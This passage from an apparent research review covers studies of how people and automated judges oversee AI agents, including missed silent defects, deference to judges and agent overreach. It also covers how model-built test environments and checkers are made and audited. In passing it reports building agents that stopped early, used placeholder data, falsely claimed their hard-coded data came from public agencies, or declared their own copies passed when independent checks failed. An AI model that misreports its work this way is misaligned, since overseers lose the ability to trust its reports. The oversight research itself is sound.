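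The next study came closer to testing judgment. Participants saw a question, the agent's finished answer and one of three kinds of summary of the episode, and said whether the answer was correct. The summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, or a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

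### What the effect sizes mean

For the last study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with links into the full log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished episodes, four with the new display and four with one like Magentic-UI's. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

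$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and $J$ is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate effects. For example, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. The difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

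| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

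The confidence ratings also became less informative. With the old display, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than a wrong one (3.64), but with the new display their confidence was almost the same for right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82). One possible reason is that the new display repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark next to it.

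Twelve people are too few to settle these questions. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed is consistent with no effect. The confidence result only just excludes zero, and it compares 11 verdicts with 11 others, some of them from the same people. When 12 people each try both displays, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations would take roughly 240 people. A study of this size is better for finding kinds of mistakes, such as trusting a log over the cart it describes, than for measuring how common they are.

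### Confident reviewers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a planted defect that made the automated checks fail, and in the last two it contained a planted *silent defect*, which passed the checks. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

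One silent defect was in code that was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers combined logs of each participant's actions with hand-coded messages and tests to find out where the review had failed:

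| What went wrong | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

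Most misses happened because nobody looked for the relevant evidence, although it was available to everyone who could run the code. If the task had been only to judge the code, the four people in the last row would have been right, and the detection rate would have risen to 45%.

That rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes. People spent longer on the scheduling task than on the refund task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) and were nearly as confident. Across all silent defects, people who succeeded averaged 10.8 minutes and those who failed averaged 5.8, but the longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't prove that the people who succeeded reviewed more carefully.

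The 39% is also only a recall figure, so a reviewer who distrusted all code would do well on it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the researchers treat the difference as suggestive. Still, overseers may be more alert in a test with many planted failures than they would be at work.

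### Preventing bad actions and noticing them

People can also oversee an agent while it runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four strategies with 48 people on the live web. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy had a clearer effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct one once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions but did not improve people's interventions to the same extent.

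A study that counts only the harm at the end can't distinguish a strategy that prevents bad actions from one that helps people notice them. Recorded episodes let a study measure noticing separately, because every overseer sees the same actions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each of the 121 complete submissions covers the same 18 actions by an assistant, such as messaging a roommate. The researchers labeled 11 of the actions in advance as required and 7 as overreach. At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Their answers can be checked against the labels, although the labels record what the researchers thought a user would want.

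### Correction or deference

People may also judge an episode with help from an automated judge. Rosset and colleagues had the outside annotators label the 106 web episodes on their own, then look at the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and say whether they agreed. This raised the verifier's kappa with the annotators' outcome labels from 0.39 to 0.63.

The annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts. Of these, 33 moved toward the judge's verdict, including 31 that went from success to failure. These changes don't necessarily mean that the annotators had missed failures, because the judge was much stricter than they were. It had rejected 62% of the episodes they accepted and accepted only 5% of those they rejected. In about five in six disagreements, the judge had rejected an episode that the annotators accepted, so most changes would have gone from success to failure even if the annotators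 had simply given in.

One annotator describes changing several judgments. In one episode, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It set the right filters but picked a car that cost more than another one visible in the results. Anyone can confirm this from the screenshot, so the change was a correction. In another episode, the agent listed the services at several UPS locations. The annotator first accepted the list because the services sounded normal, then rejected it because no screenshot showed them. The list may still have been correct, so the annotator was applying a stricter standard of evidence rather than discovering a failure.

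Agreement between annotators did not clearly improve. The share of episodes on which two of them agreed rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The study had no group that reviewed the episodes a second time without the judge's reasoning, so some of the changes may come from the second review alone.

Known outcomes would separate correction from deference, provided that the judge is sometimes wrong. Suppose reviewers disagree with a judge on 60 refund episodes, and the log shows that the judge is right on 40 of them. In both rows below, the reviewers switch to the judge's verdict 30 times:

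| Reviewers | Switches when the judge is right (40 episodes) | Switches when the judge is wrong (20 episodes) | Gain in agreement with the judge | Gain in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the judge's reasons | 28 | 2 | 30 | 26 |
| Defer half the time | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Without known outcomes, researchers can see only the gain in agreement, which is the same for both groups. Deferring to the judge still improves accuracy in this example because the judge is right more than half the time. If the judge were right on only 30 of the 60, reviewers who deferred half the time would be no more accurate.

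### How the researchers knew the right answer

None of these studies established the true outcome from logged environment state. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, because they wrote the defects and knew which test would expose each one. Rosset and colleagues took the annotators' majority vote as the true outcome, so their study has no independent standard for measuring the annotators' accuracy.

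In the opening Magentic-UI study, the researchers checked each result by hand. For a task like the pizza order, a replica could have supplied the answer with one database query. The two later studies used web research questions from AssistantBench, with stored answers that the researchers updated where the facts had changed. Such answers contain assumptions too. One question about shipping prices assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home, because a home address would require ticking a box. Chen and colleagues worked on the live web, where researchers normally can't read a site's own records.

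### The missing experiment

The natural next study would give people different views of the same fully logged episodes. Researchers could take refund episodes from a replica, half of them failures, and prepare four views:

- the agent's final reply;
- the reply and the action log;
- the reply, the log and the screenshots;
- all of these, plus read access to the final database and a list of what changed.

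Each reviewer would judge every episode once, seeing a quarter of them in each of the four views. The researchers would rotate the views so that each episode appeared equally often in all four. Reviewers would answer narrow questions, such as whether the customer received the full sum, and rate their confidence.

The reply-only view would serve as a check on the experiment. If readers seemed able to tell apart episodes with identical requests and replies, that would point to a leak in the materials. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich estimated how much a report reveals by having a model reconstruct the agent's actions from it. The model recovered about a fifth of the action log, though people might recover more or less.

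The wider views could help less than expected. Some participants in the coding study misread evidence they had produced themselves, and an automated judge that could read an account of the episode investigated the environment less. The researchers should therefore log what each reviewer opens, so they can distinguish reviewers who never looked at the payments table from those who misread it.

The study would be feasible. People took about four minutes per episode in the last Magentic-UI study, so 24 episodes would take about an hour and a half. With 36 people, each view would receive 108 verdicts on failed episodes. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of failures caught takes about 93 independent verdicts per view, and somewhat more in practice because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. A second stage would use the same episodes to measure how much reviewers defer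 to a judge, by showing them verdicts from the judge that are right or wrong according to the log.

A study with realistic failure rates would need many more people. If only one episode in twenty failed, as might happen with a good agent, collecting 93 verdicts on failures for each of the four views would take about 310 people judging 24 episodes each.

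## Building environments by hand and with models

A study that shows people different views of the same refund episodes needs a replica shop. Developers have mostly built such replicas by hand. Several groups now have language models write the software, the tasks and the checkers, in some cases for a few dollars per application. Other groups have a language model imitate the software instead.

### What hand-building involves

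Developers building a simulated shop to test agents on refunds start with the application: the order pages, the returns policy, and the tools that look up orders and issue refunds. They then add customers and past orders that fit the tasks. For example, a request to return a kettle needs a customer who bought one recently enough. For each task, they write the instruction, a reference solution that proves the task is possible, and a checker. Finally, they review the tasks, run agents on them, and fix anything ambiguous or broken. Changing a customer's order to fix one task may break another that relies on it.

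*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checks and 1.3 prepared files per task. Models wrote these, but a team building a hundred such tasks by hand would need about 690 checks and 130 files.

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) estimate in *Gym-Anything* that building an environment takes weeks of expert effort per application. There is a firmer figure for reviewing tasks, which took people an average of three hours each in Terminal-Bench 2.0. At that rate, reviewing a hundred tasks takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, not counting the time to write them.

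A small team can run a few handwritten tasks many times. For their study of progress reports, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. They ran these on seven models with several sets of instructions and 20 repetitions, which produced 50,400 test points. Because answers to the same script resemble one another, they based their statistics on the 12 scenarios. Repetition makes the result for each scenario more precise, but it doesn't show how models would behave in new scenarios.

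### First cost, upkeep and running cost

A closed replica with frozen software can keep producing correct outcomes for years, and it needs upkeep mainly to stay similar to the software people currently use. Environments that depend on the outside world need repairs just to keep working, as OSWorld's broken browser checks showed. Terminal-Bench also needed later repairs, despite its careful review.

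How developers store an environment affects how hard it is to change. Many earlier teams set up a virtual machine by hand and saved a snapshot. Other developers can't easily tell from a snapshot how it was made, and any change means repeating the manual work. In Gym-Anything, an environment consists of a configuration file and three scripts, one to install the software, one to add data and settings, and one to prepare the starting state for a particular task. Developers can compare versions of these scripts, and a new task needs only a new starting-state script. But an install script that fetches the newest version of a program will build a different environment once a newer version is released.

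Sharing checkers also reduces upkeep. OpenComputer has one checking program per application, with an average of 17.7 commands for inspecting the application's state. About 30 tasks rely on each program, so one repair can fix many tasks, but an unnoticed change in the application can also break many.

Running the agents may cost more than building the environment. On Gym-Anything's longest tasks, an episode costs about $16 with Gemini 3 Flash and $18 with GPT-5.4, so 200 episodes would cost over $3,000. *RecreationWorld* (2026) asks agents to rebuild whole applications, and an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at one of its Windows tasks took about four hours and cost an estimated $90. Refund episodes are far shorter and should cost much less.

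### Gym-Anything: one agent builds and another audits

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck wanted environments that cover the software people use at work. They started from a catalog of about 16,600 programs and used US economic data to estimate how much each one matters. Only about 3,400 were free, had a graphical interface and could run without an online account or special hardware. The researchers chose 200, and often had to replace a commercial program with the closest one that met these conditions.

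A *creation agent*, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 with a terminal and control of the screen, builds each environment. It researches the software, finds real data (such as public medical scans for a radiology program), writes the scripts, launches the program and takes screenshots to show that the program works. On its own, the agent often stopped early, used placeholder data or left the program on a setup screen, so whenever it stops, the system tells it to reread the checklist and finish what it skipped.

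An *audit agent* then inspects the screenshots, logs and scripts, and runs the environment if necessary. It lists the problems, the creation agent fixes them, and the cycle repeats. The creation agent also records what it learned in shared notes, so that later environments take less time to build. For example, one agent discovered that a web application with several services needs a check that all of them are ready before the browser opens, and later agents included this check by default.

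Once the software works, an agent writes about five difficult tasks per application and tests them in the running program. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses these as examples to write about 75 more without running anything. The system removes near-duplicates, launches each new task and has a model check whether the starting screen fits the instruction. About 80 tasks for each of 200 applications would be 16,000, and 12,103 remained, so the filters removed about a quarter.

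In a test on ten applications, the starting state was right for 88.9% of the tasks written with worked examples and 55.2% of those written without them. A task can still be unsolvable when its starting screen is correct. People checked every setup by hand for a separate set of 200 long tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that the model was bad at writing checkers. On 60 episodes, its checking scripts agreed with people only 43.3% of the time, mostly because the scripts could not read the files the agent had produced. The researchers therefore gave a judge the episode, a checklist and answers taken from the setup scripts, which are hidden from the agent. For example, one task asks for a drone operator's total flight time in October 2023, and the judge was given the answer, 135 minutes. This judge agreed with people on 93.3% of the 60 episodes, compared with 81.7% for a judge without a checklist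 or hidden answers. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. High agreement is also easier to reach when most episodes fail. The agent passed about 23% of the wider test set, so a checker that rejected everything might have agreed with people about three quarters of the time.

### OpenComputer: repairing checkers after disagreements

Wei and colleagues had more success with checking programs, because they tested and repaired the programs before using them at scale. For each application, an agent lists everything a program could inspect, such as a browser's bookmarks or the cells of a spreadsheet, and finds a reliable way to read each item. It then writes the checking program and tests it on the running application, including on cases that should fail.

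The next stage looks for errors that these tests miss:

1. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saves the final states.
2. A language model reads each episode and judges every requirement.
3. The checker judges the same final state.
4. If the two disagree, the system decides whether the agent or the checker was at fault.
5. If the checker was at fault, the system may change the checker's code or documentation, but not the saved state or the expected result. It then runs the new checker on the same state, and allows three rounds of repair.

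Across 450 of these calibration tasks, the checker and the model disagreed on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements (17% of all the tasks) to errors in the checker and repaired the checker in 68 cases, most of them in one round. Wei and colleagues then compared the checkers with human verdicts on a separate set of 120 tasks, and agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after. A model that judged the same 120 episodes from the action log and selected screenshots matched the human verdict on 95 (79%). It missed small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

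The repair process can find an error only if the checker and the model disagree. They agreed on the other 291 calibration tasks, but both may have been wrong on some of them. The improvement on the human-labeled tasks is therefore better evidence than the number of repairs.

The researchers also left out 17 tasks because code could not reliably check every requirement. In the drawing program Draw.io, for instance, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects them. Excluding these tasks keeps the labels reliable but removes some cases where an overseer would have to look at the screen.

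### WebAnything: local copies of live sites

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses models to turn a web address into a local replica of the site. An agent explores the site and records its pages, images and styles, and what changes after each action. It then builds local pages and stored data that respond the same way. For a shop, it would record what appears after a click on "Return item" and reproduce it.

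A separate agent checks a frozen version of the copy, which it can't edit. This agent usually runs on the same model as the builder but doesn't share its working context. If the copy contradicts the recorded evidence, the builder repairs it. If the evidence isn't enough to determine how the real site behaves, the system collects more from the site. Finished copies start from fixed data, which researchers can restore between episodes.

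The agent can see only what the site sends to a browser, so it has to guess at the server's hidden rules. This guesswork matters to researchers who want to predict how an agent will do on the real shop, but it matters less in a test of overseers, since the replica's own database still shows whether the replica issued a refund.

Model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site across 84 sites in an 85-site collection, and checking accounted for about a third of the total. The average excludes browser costs and some calls without a recorded price. Of the 85 sites, 59 passed their checks, 15 were stuck because the real site blocked access, 6 failed and 5 had no report. The acceptance rules changed during the project, so 59 out of 85 is only a rough success rate.

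The builder's own checks were unreliable. In 219 cases, the builder reported that its copy had passed. The checking agent passed 56 of these, failed 139, and could not reach a verdict on 24 because access to the source was blocked. Only 39 of the failures came with concrete evidence of a defect, and only one had records showing that both checks had examined the same version of the same thing. In that case, the builder had found no broken images on a site's 25 pages, but the checking agent found some on three archive pages. The other failures may partly reflect different versions or stricter tests.

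A replica can look right and still work badly. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, people preferred WebAnything's copies in 12 cases to WebHarbor's, which people and coding agents built together. They rated the other two as ties. But on the same five sites, WebHarbor's copies passed 23 of 30 tests of searches, forms and similar functions, while WebAnything's passed 19. The sample is small, but a test of overseers depends on these functions working. If a refund button looks right but stores nothing, every agent that clicks it and reports a refund will appear to have made a false claim.

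Xie and colleagues did not measure what it takes to keep their replicas current. Even checking whether a replica is current can be difficult. When they revisited five real sites to compare 12 pages, they could not use eight of the pages because the site refused access or showed a login page.

### EnvScaler: worlds written as programs

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to build environments from a large collection of published tasks instead of copying an existing application. The model infers what kind of system each task would need, such as a hotel booking desk, then plans the data, rules and tools and writes them as a single Python program. The average environment has about 19 tools.

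A *testing agent* that can't see the code then makes 100 calls to each environment's tools, some deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. A *checking agent* reads the code, the reply and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. The system keeps the environment if at least 85 of the 100 calls pass. For each environment it keeps, a model writes the starting data, a task that fits the data, a list of conditions and a small function that checks each condition in the final state. This produced 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios.

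A pass mark of 85% is low for an oversight experiment. If each call went wrong 15% of the time, only about 9% of 15-call episodes would be free of faults. This is the worst case the filter allows. Many environments will have done better, and some of the failed calls may have been the checking agent's mistakes.

On average, an environment costs about $1.02 to generate, three quarters of which goes to testing, and a scenario costs about six cents. At these rates, the whole collection cost about $640 in model calls, not counting environments that failed the filter. The programs handle only text, so they can't supply screenshots for an overseer. They also leave out delays, network trouble and other faults of real systems, and a model invented their business rules.

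### Worlds played by a language model

A model can invent every tool result, as in Petri. This works for any tool the researchers can describe, but the model may get the results wrong.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can imitate software. The researchers ran tool calls in EnvScaler's environments and recorded each call's reply and the state before and after it. They then gave seven models the earlier state, the call and the tool's source code, and asked for the reply and a list of changes to the state. Because the recorded results came from real code, the researchers could compare the models' answers with them exactly. The 400 test cases come from 167 environments.

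The models were right at least 99% of the time when the call should leave the state unchanged, but they got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it should change something. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. It ranged from 36% to 72% across models for a single change and was at most 4% for five changes.

In the refund shop, one refund might add a payment record, change the order's status, update the customer's balance, return the kettle to stock and add a log entry. A model simulating the shop might reply "refund issued" and change the status but fail to update the balance and the stock. In the test, models often missed side effects like these.

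For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states that involved three or more changes came with exactly the right reply, so an agent would see a normal confirmation and carry on.

The test is harsh in some ways. Some tools store the current time, which a model can't know without running the code, one wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, and the models answered without extended reasoning. But the test was easier than simulating a whole episode, because the models received the correct state before every call. During a whole episode, a simulator usually has to work out the current state from the conversation so far, and its mistakes can accumulate. Even a model that got single-change calls right 72% of the time would get three in a row right only about 37% of the time.

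When code runs a simulated shop, researchers can check whether a refund record exists, whatever the tool replied. A model simulating the shop might write "refund issued" at one step and show an unpaid order three steps later. If one overseer then accepts the episode and another rejects it, researchers have no separate record to check. Asking the model to keep a written copy of the database doesn't solve this, because the copy may also be wrong.

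Researchers can still know some outcomes when a model simulates the environment. The agent's tool calls are real, so they can tell whether it requested a refund, skipped an eligibility check or tried to attack an outside system, but not whether the customer received the money. Researchers can also have a model simulate only the people and use code to keep the records, as τ-bench does with its simulated customers.

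The system in *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) can call 5,571 working online tools or have a model imitate their replies. The paper reports that the two setups rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.883 between the rankings. This is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show that individual outcomes are right. If a simulation got one outcome in five wrong at random, agents that truly succeed in 80% and 60% of episodes would score 68% and 56%, and would still be ranked in the correct order.

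### Are generated environments good enough to test overseers?

Developers mainly generate environments to train agents. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a computer-using model, they built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks and had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors to run them. Training can help even if some labels are wrong. After training on WebAnything episodes, a small model solved 31 of 91 tasks on an outside benchmark, up from 22. Wrong labels do more harm in a test of overseers because they are taken as the truth.

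The hardest errors to find are those that the task, the software and the checker share. Suppose a model writes a returns policy under which the restocking fee doesn't apply to shipping, but then writes a refund tool that charges the fee on shipping too. If the model takes the expected refund from the tool, the reference solution will run and pass the checker. An overseer who reads the policy and rejects the refund will be right, but the experiment will record the rejection as an error. Because the shop is fictional, a strange rule does no harm if the policy, the tool and the checker all follow it.

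EnvScaler is exposed to this risk because models write and test every part. As evidence of quality, Song and colleagues report that another model's high ratings of the environments were in line with their own judgments, and that stronger agents scored higher on the tasks. The agents' scores show only that the checkers can rank agents, and checkers with many random errors could do that too.

Other teams compared generated checkers or websites with human verdicts, a separate checking agent's verdicts or fixed tests:

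| What the researchers tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything's checking scripts | Human verdicts on 60 episodes | Agreed on 43% |
| Gym-Anything's judge with hidden answers | Human verdicts on the same 60 episodes | Agreed on 93% |
| OpenComputer's checkers before repair | Human verdicts on 120 tasks | Agreed on 85% |
| OpenComputer's checkers after repair | Human verdicts on the same 120 tasks | Agreed on 94% |
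| WebAnything's copies that had passed the builder's own check | A separate checking agent, usually on the same model, 219 cases | 56 passed, 139 failed, 24 blocked |
| WebAnything's copies of five sites | 30 tests of their functions | 19 passed |

The first versions were often poor, and having someone other than the builder check them made a large difference. OpenComputer's repaired checkers may be good enough for a first experiment. If the people were always right and errors were independent, an overseer with a true accuracy of 95% would score about 90% against these checkers and 82% against the unrepaired ones. Reviewing disagreements by hand would recover most of the difference.

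Using a different model for the auditor than for the builder helps somewhat. On ten Gym-Anything applications, an auditor using a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than one using the builder's model. Both auditors found all the critical problems, and most of the additional ones were minor. In one case, the builder claimed in code comments that a laboratory system's patient data came from public health agencies. The auditor using the same model accepted the data as realistic, while the other read the script and found that the builder had hard-coded it.

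RecreationWorld tests an agent's rebuilt application by comparing it with the original. Models help write the tests, but the expected results come from operating the original. The researchers replayed every test on a clean copy, dropped any that failed or gave unstable results, and had people review the rest. They did this for 250 applications and websites on five platforms.

A refund study could use this method. Researchers could install an open-source shop, issue a refund through its administration pages and record what the shop stores. The checker would look for those changes, so no model would have to predict them. The tests could still be incomplete, for example if nobody tried a partial refund.

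People can also check a random sample of the labels. Finding no errors in a sample of 59 episodes would put the true error rate below about 5%. At four minutes per episode, as in the last Magentic-UI study, this would take about four hours for one environment and nearly 800 hours for 200. A study of overseers needs only a few hundred episodes, so two or three well-checked environments would serve it better than hundreds of unchecked ones.
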